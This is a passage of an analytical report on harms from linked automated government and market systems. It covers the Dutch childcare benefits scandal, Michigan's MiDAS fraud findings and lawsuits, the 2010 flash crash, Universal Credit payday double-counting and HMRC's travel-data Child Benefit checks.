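Enbergs and colleagues use the case to study "digital cages", in which an error in linked records shuts a person out of public services and the person cannot get it corrected. The term comes from *The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018), a study of the Dutch civil registry. Nouws (2022) defines it as rigid algorithms and information systems "creating [their] own reality".

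In *The Digital Cage*, a talk about a book on the subject, Widlak gives the example of Esther, who travels abroad for work too often. Because of how the registry records her, she loses almost everything from her parking permit to her right to vote. Each office relies on the registry, as it should, and no office decided that she should lose all these things together.

A parent in the childcare benefits scandal first had to work out what was wrong, because the tax office asked for more evidence but refused to explain which documents were missing or false. If the office had shared a fraud signal, the parent would also have had to find out who had received it, and correcting the original database would not necessarily correct the copies. Enbergs found no appeal process at the collection centre for people it treated as fraudsters, and no log of how decisions in the database were made.

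A wrong record can keep causing new decisions, including at offices that never saw the original file, whereas a wrong debt ends when a court cancels it.

### The courts and the three questions

Most parts of the Dutch system worked as officials had designed them. The risk model scored applications, the thresholds triggered labels, and the collection centre collected debts. The exceptions were mainly in record-keeping, where staff entered signals inconsistently and one office misunderstood another's checkbox.

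The legality of the designs was less clear-cut than in Australia. The risk model broke data protection law, and the 2020 inquiry found that the tax office had unlawfully stopped payments to the CAF 11 parents. But for years the courts approved the recovery rule. When some parents won in lower courts, the tax office appealed to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, which overruled those decisions. It held that the general legal principle of proportionality, under which an order's harm must not outweigh its purpose, could not apply to reclaimed childcare benefit.

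On October 23, 2019, the Division reversed itself in two judgments. It allowed the office to award part of the benefit when parents had paid part of the costs, and required the office to weigh the consequences for the parents. The judges reached this result under the statute's existing wording, which did not change until January 2021. The Venice Commission adds that the Division had already been weighing proportionality in other cases about income-based benefits.

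An official in 2015 could therefore say truthfully that the highest court supported the rule. But in 2005, when parliament was drafting the law, the Council of State's own advisory division had objected to the lack of a hardship clause. In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble.

The courts also checked cases one at a time. In 2019 the judges explained that the "large number of similar cases" before them had shown how serious the consequences were. The Venice Commission suggested that information about the wider harm had not passed effectively from the district courts to the top of the court system. It also noted that the tax office had apparently left its general instructions out of the files it gave the courts.

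Changing the recovery rule alone would have prevented most of the ruinous debts that followed small mistakes. By the test applied to Robodebt, the scandal was therefore mainly a failure of policy, which the courts prolonged. Even with a different rule, parents in CAF 11 would still have lost payments despite doing nothing wrong, the model would have scored foreigners as higher risks, and unverified signals would have circulated.

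The "1x1" box is the best evidence of harm from a connection between offices, because the error arose when one office misunderstood what another meant. Even there, telling the collection centre what the box meant would have been enough to fix the problem.

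## Michigan's MiDAS: what audits and court records show

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify people it had overpaid, decide whether they had lied, and collect the money with penalties. MiDAS could take a case from the first suspicion to the seizure of a tax refund without anyone reading it, whereas staff at the Dutch tax office had opened the files of parents the office labelled as deliberate wrongdoers by default. The Michigan agency later reviewed its cases from this period and withdrew most of its accusations.

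The fullest description of MiDAS comes from Cahoo v. SAS, a lawsuit by former claimants. In *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", fixed sequences of rules that the agency had supplied.

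### From a wage report to a finding of fraud

Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, and MiDAS flagged cases where the two did not match. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an earlier appeal to the federal Sixth Circuit court, alleged that MiDAS found fraud whenever someone reported no income for a week in a quarter when they had earned some. Someone who lost a job in May and truthfully reported no income in June would fit that description.

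If the employer gave no weekly figures and the claimant had no convincing ones, the agency spread the quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, which had the same effect as averaging in Australia. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice that listed her wages as $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in spring 2014 and the overpayment as $362 a week. She cited the identical figures as evidence of averaging. Other cases began when a former employer objected that the person had quit, which can disqualify a claimant from benefits.

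MiDAS then sent a questionnaire. People who had agreed to "go green" got an email telling them to check their online account and had 10 days to reply. People who got the questionnaire by mail had 14 days. The agency often sent it long after the benefits had ended. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting in June 2013, and her questionnaire appeared online in May 2014. She argued that she had no reason to check her account, because the email was generic and she was no longer claiming benefits. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire went to an address she said she had left.

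Lawson quoted the form in *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, a March 2021 ruling in the same case. The form mentioned "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" but did not specify the question. It warned that the agency would otherwise decide on "available information", without explaining that this meant a finding of fraud. The agency's older form had told people what their employer had reported and what was at stake.

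If the person did not reply in time, the logic trees required a finding that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person also said that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS was not programmed to assess intent.

The software then issued a notice explaining why the person had been ineligible, a second notice accusing them of deceit without giving reasons, and a list of overpayments. The two notices had the same title and form number. People had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that they could appeal later with a good reason.

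### Penalties and collection

The penalty was twice the overpayment if that was under $500, and four times if it was $500 or more. Government Technology described the quadruple penalty as the highest in the nation. In Cole's second case, the sums were:

overpayment = 13 × $362 = $4,706

penalty = 4 × $4,706 = $18,824

A finding of fraud therefore made the total demand five times as large as the disputed benefit, before interest.

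If nobody appealed, MiDAS sent a demand letter, then requests to intercept state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages. It collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk this way between 2014 and 2016.

Staff who handled the later steps did not check the earlier ones. The manager of the collections unit testified that her staff had no role in judging whether a fraud finding was right, and that she had no power to stop collection. When people called with questions about the finding, her staff told them to hang up and dial customer service, because agency policy barred transferring calls between its toll-free numbers. Staff in the bankruptcy unit assembled files for the attorney general's office and also had no procedure for spotting invalid findings.

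Even people who objected in time could lose money. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested through the agency's website, according to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency forwarded the protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency intercepted his tax refund. Three months later it looked at the information he had submitted, concluded he had been eligible all along, and declared its findings "null and void". It returned the money.

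The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to House Fiscal Agency figures that the Small Business Association of Michigan reported. The association noted that others had linked this growth to MiDAS.

### How often the findings were wrong

Michigan's Auditor General, who checks the work of state agencies, published an audit of MiDAS in February 2016 and one of services to claimants in April, according to the office's *Archive 2016*. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the MiDAS auditors found that judges had upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that people appealed, compared with 21 percent of the agency's other decisions. Judges modified or sent back some of the remaining fraud cases, so the figure does not mean that 92 percent of these people were innocent. The backlog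 of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

In the April report, which Lawson quotes, auditors judged most of the agency's letters clear but found a serious weakness in how it handled suspected fraud. They wrote that the agency needed to give people "the facts and rationale" behind the suspicion.

The best-known error rate comes from the agency, which announced in December 2016 that it had reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned 93 percent of them (FOX 17, *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*, 2016). Michigan Building Trades (2017) put the exact number overturned at 20,965. The Sixth Circuit attributed the 93 percent to the Auditor General in 2019, but the plaintiffs' lawyers later conceded that the state had never produced an Auditor General report with that figure and that they had taken it from news articles.

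The agency finished a larger review in August 2017 and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 cases, or 70 percent. If the first group includes all 22,427 cases from the earlier announcement, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest of that group. The 93 percent rate therefore probably comes from an unusually bad batch, although 85 percent is still high.

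These figures count failed fraud accusations, which are not the same as false debts. The agency wrote that in most of the reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Mendyk, for example, accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake, though she later signed a settlement admitting fraud. The review also left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

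The reversal rate for investigators' cases in the table is about half the rate for the computer's, but the difference may come from the cases themselves, because the agency did not send cases to investigators at random. Suppose that fraud findings based on silence are wrong 90 percent of the time and all others 40 percent of the time, whoever handles them. If silence accounts for 90 percent of the computer's cases and 8 percent of the investigators' cases, the reversal rates would be 85 and 44 percent, even if the investigators made no difference. The agency did not publish the breakdown that would rule this out.

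It is also unclear how much of the work the staff did. Employees opened both of Cole's cases, but the software then moved each from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. An agency witness said an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, yet the log showed "batch", the marker for an automatic change, beside steps that took place seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

When staff decided cases, they used the same logic trees. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the agency's interim figures for 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 47.5 percent of them. In 72 percent of those reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reviewers withdrew such findings unless the employer supplied weekly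 figures, and many employers were slow to do so.

More than two in five of the cases involving staff also failed, so their involvement was not enough to prevent errors reliably. The comparison cannot show how many errors they did prevent.

### Who could be sued

The first federal lawsuit, Zynda v. Arwood, ended in a settlement in early 2017. The agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records it could match to particular weeks, and delay collection during appeals, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

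Bauserman and two others had sued the agency in state court, seeking damages for the loss of their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. The agency argued that they could not claim money for a breach of the state constitution. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against the agency 4–3. It held that people can sue the state for such damages unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenting judges objected that only the legislature could create a right to damages.

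The court had ruled in 2019 that the deadline for suing ran from the day the agency first took someone's property, which let Bauserman and Teddy Broe continue but excluded the third plaintiff, Karl Williams. The state settled the class action for $20 million in fall 2022, according to Bridge Michigan.

The Cahoo plaintiffs instead sued 19 agency employees and three contractors, two of whom remained in the case. FAST Enterprises configured the software and agreed to develop templates for the letters. CSG Government Solutions advised the agency on detecting fraud, helped write the request for bids and managed the project. FAST argued that it had only followed the agency's instructions, and CSG argued that it had no power to set policy. The officials blamed MiDAS. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit wrote that "MiDAS did not create itself" and rejected the officials' argument.

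In 2021 Lawson decided that both companies could face trial. CSG had recommended spreading wages, and the request for bids called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". FAST had built the system and promised that it would comply with the law. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had also helped word the questionnaires. Lawson held that the agency's role as final decision-maker did not automatically protect the companies, though he did not find either of them liable.

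Lawson also let the claims proceed against Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director from 2014, and Stephen Geskey, who led its policy group. The Sixth Circuit reversed that part of the ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Officials are immune from such claims unless they violate clearly established law. The four remaining plaintiffs had lost money only months or years after the findings and had several chances to appeal in between. No earlier case had made clear that forms like these were inadequate in that situation. The judges did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

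By then the district court had refused to let the case proceed as a class action. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled in June 2023. MiDAS was still in use that December, when the agency announced in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) that it would replace it.

### Where a mismatch became intent

Moffet-Massey testified that, apart from a "hiccup here or there", MiDAS did what officials thought it was supposed to do. But she switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after employees reported that MiDAS was adding them to problems such as late filing, which normally don't involve fraud. Government Technology reported that the agency would neither confirm nor deny that data had been damaged in the move from its 30-year-old mainframe.

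The specification was the larger problem. State law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. In September 2015 the Department of Labor told Moffet-Massey that an automated system could not make fraud findings. That November the department formally found a violation of federal rules. Geskey testified that he had repeatedly advised against using the logic trees for fraud because fraud findings needed "competent material and substantial evidence".

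Two default rules turned a mismatch into an accusation. One averaged earnings to fill in weekly figures the employer had not reported, and the other treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of intent. Without the second rule, people who did not reply would have avoided the quadruple penalty. Cole's demand would have fallen from $23,530 to $4,706, though the smaller debt would still have been based on averaging. Protecting people who did reply from the penalty would also have required removing the rule that treated certain answers as proof of intent. All three rules would be unreasonable even if a clerk applied them by hand.

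Other parts were reasonable on their own. Comparing wages with claims is a sensible way to choose cases for review, and collecting a properly established debt automatically saves work. CSG had also recommended that an examiner review the software's decisions and that the questionnaire explain the accusation and the sums involved. The agency adopted CSG's advice on averaging but left out these protections.

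The strongest evidence of harm from combining reasonable parts concerns the online accounts. Email suits people who are currently claiming and expect messages from the agency, and a 10-day deadline may be fair to someone watching for a letter. But MiDAS used both to question people about benefits that had ended months earlier, then treated a failure to reply as proof of intent.

The individual cases are less clear than the general problem. Someone opened Cahoo's account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails. She may have seen the form and not understood that it accused her of anything, or she may never have read it. Judge Lawson left that question for a trial.

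## The 2010 flash crash: what trading records show

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, trading programs in the United States caused harm within minutes, whereas Michigan's linked rules took weeks or months to turn a mismatch into a seized tax refund. Share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5 to 6 percent and rebounded almost as quickly.

The exchange where the crash began recorded the buyer's and seller's accounts for every trade. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used these records to check what each group of traders did. All four researchers had worked for the futures regulator as employees or contractors, and the official report drew on an early version of their paper, so the paper and the report are not fully independent.

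### Futures, shares and trading programs

A futures contract on a share index is a bet on the index's level at a later date. The E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract is worth $50 times the index. If the index falls from 1,100 to 1,056, the buyer of a contract loses 44 × $50 = $2,200, and the seller gains the same amount. A fund that owns shares can therefore sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall without selling the shares.

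Investors can also buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades on stock exchanges. If the E-mini drops to 1,090 while SPY's price still corresponds to an index level of 1,095, a trader can buy the E-mini, sell SPY and make about $250 per contract, ignoring costs. This trade, called arbitrage, keeps the two prices close together, but it also passes selling from one market to the other.

An investor with a very large sell order often uses a program to release it in small pieces, because offering everything at once would push the price down. High-frequency traders use faster programs, which can send orders within thousandths of a second. They buy and sell all day but never hold much, so they can keep a contract they buy only until they find another buyer.

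### Thirteen minutes of selling

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on the crash that October. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the report's summary. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, worries about Greek government debt had already pulled share prices down, and orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

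At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against further falls. The regulators did not name the company, but many people blamed Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. About 250 firms traded the contract between 2 and 3 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, and the regulators' first report highlighted one that only sold.

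The company set its program to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly this filled the order. Within the previous year, the company had made a similar sale using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in that earlier sale, compared with 20 minutes on May 6.

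High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers and built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these. The price fell 3 percent in four minutes, and arbitrage spread the fall to SPY.

With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 percent, and the orders waiting to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

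### How volume can drive selling

The selling program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. This assumption is often sensible, but it fails when the same contracts keep changing hands.

Suppose traders exchange 100,000 contracts in a minute, and investors who plan to hold contracts will buy 9,000 a minute. A program that sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume will sell 9,000, which these investors can absorb. If fast traders resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 300,000 in a minute, the program will sell 27,000 in the next. The investors will still buy only 9,000, so 18,000 contracts will have no lasting buyer.

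The program's own sales can start this loop. Let S be its sales per minute, and let k be the number of times each contract it sells changes hands in that minute, including the first sale. If everyone else's trading adds 100,000 contracts, sales settle where

S = 0.09 × (100,000 + kS)

S = 9,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09k)

The program sells about 9,900 contracts a minute if each contract changes hands once, 16,400 if each changes hands five times, and 90,000 if each changes hands ten times. If k is above 11.1, sales keep growing every minute until the order runs out. Like the two booksellers' multipliers, k depends on how the programs interact, so the fund company could not have worked it out from its own rule.

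The regulators concluded that the real program sped up as volume rose. But the illustration exaggerates its pace, since the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, an average of 2,600 a minute.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it guards against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next order. If such a chain would move the E-mini more than six index points, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction sets the price at which trading resumes.

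During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in roughly five and a half minutes, or 7,300 a minute, nearly three times its average pace during the fall. The price rose anyway because more people were willing to buy, so the program's pace alone cannot explain which way the market moved.

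The regulators and CME both credited the five-second pause with giving traders time to return. That explanation is plausible, but the pause started at the very bottom of an extreme fall, when bargain hunters might have arrived anyway, and we can't know what would have happened without it.

### Shares for a penny

Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. Firms told regulators in interviews that they had worried about bad data, their own losses, and a possible catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and many stopped trading altogether.

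Firms also feared that exchanges would cancel some of their trades. Suppose a firm buys a share whose price has collapsed for $10 and sells it elsewhere for $30. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm owes a share it doesn't have and may have to pay far more than $10 to replace it. Cancellations were meant to remedy bad prices, but the fear of them discouraged buyers who could have corrected those prices.

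At the same time, falling prices triggered small investors' stop orders, and brokers that usually filled their customers' orders themselves began sending them to the exchanges. For some of these orders, the only prices available were "stub quotes", typically offers to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000. Market makers, firms that commit to posting both a buying and a selling price, used stub quotes as placeholders when they did not want to trade. Programs instructed to trade at the best available price accepted these quotes.

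More than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled all of these after the market closed. Trades that missed the 60 percent cutoff stood, so someone who had sold a $40 share for $17 did not get it back.

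CME Group notes that nobody cancelled or disputed a trade in its share index futures. It presents this as a sign of an orderly market, but it also means people who sold at the bottom had to accept the price. Anyone who sold one E-mini at that price and bought it back 50 points higher lost $2,500.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every regular E-mini trade during the day sessions of May 3 to 6. More than 15,000 accounts took part. The records included each trade's price, quantity and time to the nearest second, as well as the exact order of the trades. They also showed which side had been waiting with an offer and which had accepted it.

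The researchers first looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a large position. To qualify, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its end-of-day position could average no more than 5 percent of its daily volume, and its typical minute-by-minute deviation from that position could be no more than 0.5 percent of daily volume. An account trading 100,000 contracts a day could therefore end the day having bought up to 5,000 more than it sold, or the reverse, with typical swings of no more than 500 around that figure. The researchers called the 16 accounts with the most trades "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on an average day, "Market Makers".

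The researchers classified these accounts by how they traded before May 6, so they could test whether the accounts behaved differently that day. Both groups reached the limits of what they would hold. The high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts and the market makers never held more than 1,500, while the sale was for 75,000.

The high-frequency accounts kept trading. Their share of volume fell from 34 percent to 29 percent, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded about 77 percent more contracts than on an average day that week. As prices fell, the link between price changes and these accounts' buying and selling looked much as it had on the previous three days, but that link changed for the slower market makers.

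The high-frequency accounts normally did some of their selling just before the price dropped. On the three days before the crash, they made 34 percent of all sales in which the seller accepted a waiting buyer's best price, but 55 percent of the last such sales before that price fell. Their share of such sales at the new, lower price was 15 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that the fast traders reacted to new information before slower traders could update their offers.

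The evidence that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour is limited. The decline lasted only 808 seconds, and the statistical model accounts for about 2 percent of the second-by-second changes in their holdings, so a moderate change could have gone undetected. Still, the records show that these traders did not simply leave the market, and they contain no clear sign of a malfunction. The same trading habits could help match buyers and sellers on a calm day but leave a large sale without enough buyers on May 6.

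### Two objections to the official account

On the day the report came out, CME Group (2010) disputed its emphasis on the fund company's program. CME pointed out that the program accounted for less than 5 percent of E-mini sales in the three and a half minutes before the bottom, when the price fell fastest. It also pointed out that more than half of the program's selling came while the market was rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and a large customer, but the regulators' figures support the second point.

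The 5 percent figure also suggests that the volume loop was weaker than the 9 percent rule implies. Delay could explain part of the gap, since the program responded to the previous minute's trading. If volume doubles in a minute, 9 percent of the old volume is only 4.5 percent of the new. But delay alone would keep the share below 5 percent only if volume grew by about 80 percent every minute, or nearly eightfold over the whole period.

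Some of the program's orders may also have gone unfilled. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. *The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) reanalysed the sale, and an earlier version of the paper reported that half of the program's orders were "market orders", which accept whatever price is available. The other half set a minimum price and could have gone unfilled when the market fell below it.

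CME's figure does not rule out the program as a cause, however, because when a fast trader bought a contract from the program and resold it, the resale counted as the fast trader's. The regulators also looked at investors who were building or reducing positions rather than passing contracts along. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers among them sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while the buyers took about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, the sellers' total would have been 45,000, which the buyers could have absorbed. This calculation assumes that everyone else would have acted the same way, which is doubtful, since some buyers may have bought only because the price had dropped.

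Menkveld and Yueshen's main proposal is that arbitrage between the futures and share markets broke down, so the fund company could reach only the buyers in its own market, futures. In the official account, by contrast, arbitrage worked and spread the fall from futures to shares. At the bottom, at 2:45:28, the E-mini had buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, while SPY had the equivalent of 1,200. Working arbitrage would have let the fund company's sale reach both sets of buyers.

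Writing about the research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the pair say that share prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash. The first shares affected were also the first to crash. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, likewise found that the way trading was split among many venues helped explain the extreme price moves.

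If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, part of the harm came from markets losing their connection to each other, so a regulator who cut the links between them to stop the contagion could have made things worse. The two call their evidence "suggestive". The timing fits their explanation, but general panic could also have disrupted arbitrage and prices together, starting with the most fragile shares.

### Orders that never became trades

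Records of completed trades do not include orders that traders cancelled before anyone accepted them. Those orders became important in April 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home in London. US prosecutors accused him of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders without intending to trade, to mislead others about supply or demand.

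Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud in November 2016, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). Greenberg Traurig's *The US Attorney, CFTC and Navinder Sarao* (2016) says he admitted placing large orders on one side of the market to give a false impression of interest. The CFTC sought more than $38 million from him and a permanent trading ban. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

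The prosecution established that Sarao was sending other traders in this market false signals, but not how far prices would have fallen without him. The regulators had not mentioned fake orders in their 2010 summary, and the trade records used by Kirilenko and colleagues could not have revealed them. To measure Sarao's effect, researchers need the full list of orders, including cancelled ones, and some way to tell how other programs responded to his orders.

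Trade records can establish who sold, how much and in what order without relying on anyone's memory or honesty, and they allow a comparison with ordinary days. But unlike the Robodebt commission's documents, they do not show what anyone knew or intended. The E-mini records also cover only one contract on one exchange, so the regulators relied partly on interviews to find out what happened in shares. Even for the E-mini, Kirilenko and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about cause, because traders respond to prices and move them at the same time.

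### Lawful programs, poor choices

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit". Most of the known components met their specifications. The fund company's program followed trading volume, the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and the firms trading shares paused after sharp price moves. As with the booksellers, though, outsiders mostly inferred the high-frequency traders' rules from what their programs did.

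Sarao's orders were unlawful. The fund company's sale was legitimate, according to CME, but its choice of program is harder to defend. The company had previously used a method that took account of price and time, but it chose one that ignored both on a day when the market was already under strain. A price limit would probably have slowed or stopped the selling between 2:41 and 2:45. Changing this one component might therefore have prevented much of the harm in the E-mini, although the program caused that harm only because demand was thin and traders quickly passed contracts on.

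Eliminating stub quotes would also have been a simple fix for the penny trades, because an order to sell at any price would then have waited for a real buyer. Market makers used the quotes to meet a duty to post prices, but the quotes were unsuitable for a market in which programs would trade at those prices.

The best evidence that the systems caused harm in combination is that many firms trading shares withdrew at once. Each had a good reason to stop when prices made no sense, and the regulators noted that one firm's departure might barely affect the market. When many left together, small investors' orders had nobody to trade with. Ordering one firm to stay would have exposed it to large losses without replacing the others. The existing market-wide circuit breakers, which pause all trading after a large enough fall, did not trip that day. Within five weeks, regulators approved new ones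 for individual shares.

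## Incident reports from other linked automated systems

In four other incidents, as in the flash crash, the components are easier to defend than the rules behind Robodebt or MiDAS. Two of the incidents affected British benefits, and a court and an auditor examined them. The other two were an Amazon outage and a traffic jam of driverless cars, and most public evidence about them comes from the companies responsible.

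### Two salaries in one month

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, whether or not they work. The amount depends on what the claimant received in a monthly "assessment period", whose start day is set by the date of the claim. Employers report wages to the tax authority as they pay them, and the benefits software uses those reports. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered what happens when payday falls close to the start of the period.

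Danielle Johnson, who worked in a school canteen, claimed on August 31, 2017, so each of her periods began on the last day of a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day. Whenever a month ended on a weekend or public holiday, her pay arrived just before the new period began, so the software counted two salaries in one period and none in the next.

March 2018 ended on a Saturday, the day after Good Friday, so many employers paid on Thursday, March 29. Suppose a parent earns £800 a month and would receive £1,000 in benefit with no earnings. In 2018 a parent who also got help with housing costs could keep the first £192 of earnings in each period, known as the work allowance, and lost 63 pence of benefit for every pound above it:

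benefit = £1,000 − 0.63 × (earnings − £192)

| | March pay arrives March 31 | March pay arrives March 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings counted, February 28 to March 30 | £800 | £1,600 |
| Benefit for that period | £616.96 | £112.96 |
| Earnings counted, March 31 to April 29 | £800 | £0 |
| Benefit for that period | £616.96 | £1,000.00 |
| Total benefit | £1,233.92 | £1,112.96 |

The early payday costs the parent £120.96, which is 63 percent of the allowance that went unused in the period without pay. The judgment's calendar for 2018 has four such periods, so the loss over the year would be about £484. Johnson told the court she was losing about £500.

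The swings in income also left another claimant, Erin Barrett, about £1,800 behind on her rent. Claire Woods gave up plans for a career in the National Health Service because it pays on the last working day, and took a secretarial job with a safer payday. Her council tax also doubled after a two-salary period because her local council tied her discount to her Universal Credit.

The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants. The government argued that an automated system needs simple rules, that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, and that correcting each case by hand would take an hour and a half. The judges answered that anyone can predict weekends and holidays years ahead. They accepted the government's reading of the regulations, but ruled that refusing to add an exception was irrational.

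In October 2020 a minister introduced regulations that let officials move a salary to a different period, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, the Upper Tribunal (2023) set aside four decisions from 2020 that had awarded a claimant nothing because two salaries fell in the same period. Officials had made two of those decisions after the Court of Appeal's ruling.

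The payroll reports pass the three-question test. The Court of Appeal found them neither inaccurate nor late. The tax authority advised employers who paid early to report the usual payday, but that would not necessarily have helped people whose contracts specified the last working day of the month, the most common monthly payday. The benefits software also did what the regulations required. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, a law article on the case, Meers describes the double counting as an arbitrary consequence of the system's design.

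The harm depended on both calendars, and Woods's sister, whose period began on the 15th, was unaffected. But the fault was in the benefit rule, because one exception there would have prevented the harm. The fault was hard to see without also looking at paydays. Of the four patterns, this is a wrong response to another component's signal, because the software treated an early payday as a change in income.

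### Missing return journeys

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK. To find parents who had moved abroad without telling it, HMRC asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to identify claimants whose flight records suggested they had been abroad for at least 12 weeks. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants between August and October 2025 and immediately stopped their payments.

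Airlines supplied the passenger details before departure, so the records included people who never travelled. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions one such family, whose child had a seizure at the airport. The data also left out ferries and trains. A family could fly from Belfast, return through Dublin, drive home across the land border and appear to have emigrated. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish where someone lived.

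In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records and removed claimants who were still working in the UK. For the full rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff. It considered the search too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, so some parents came under suspicion over absences from before their child was born. HMRC noticed the longer period only after the rollout had begun.

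| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

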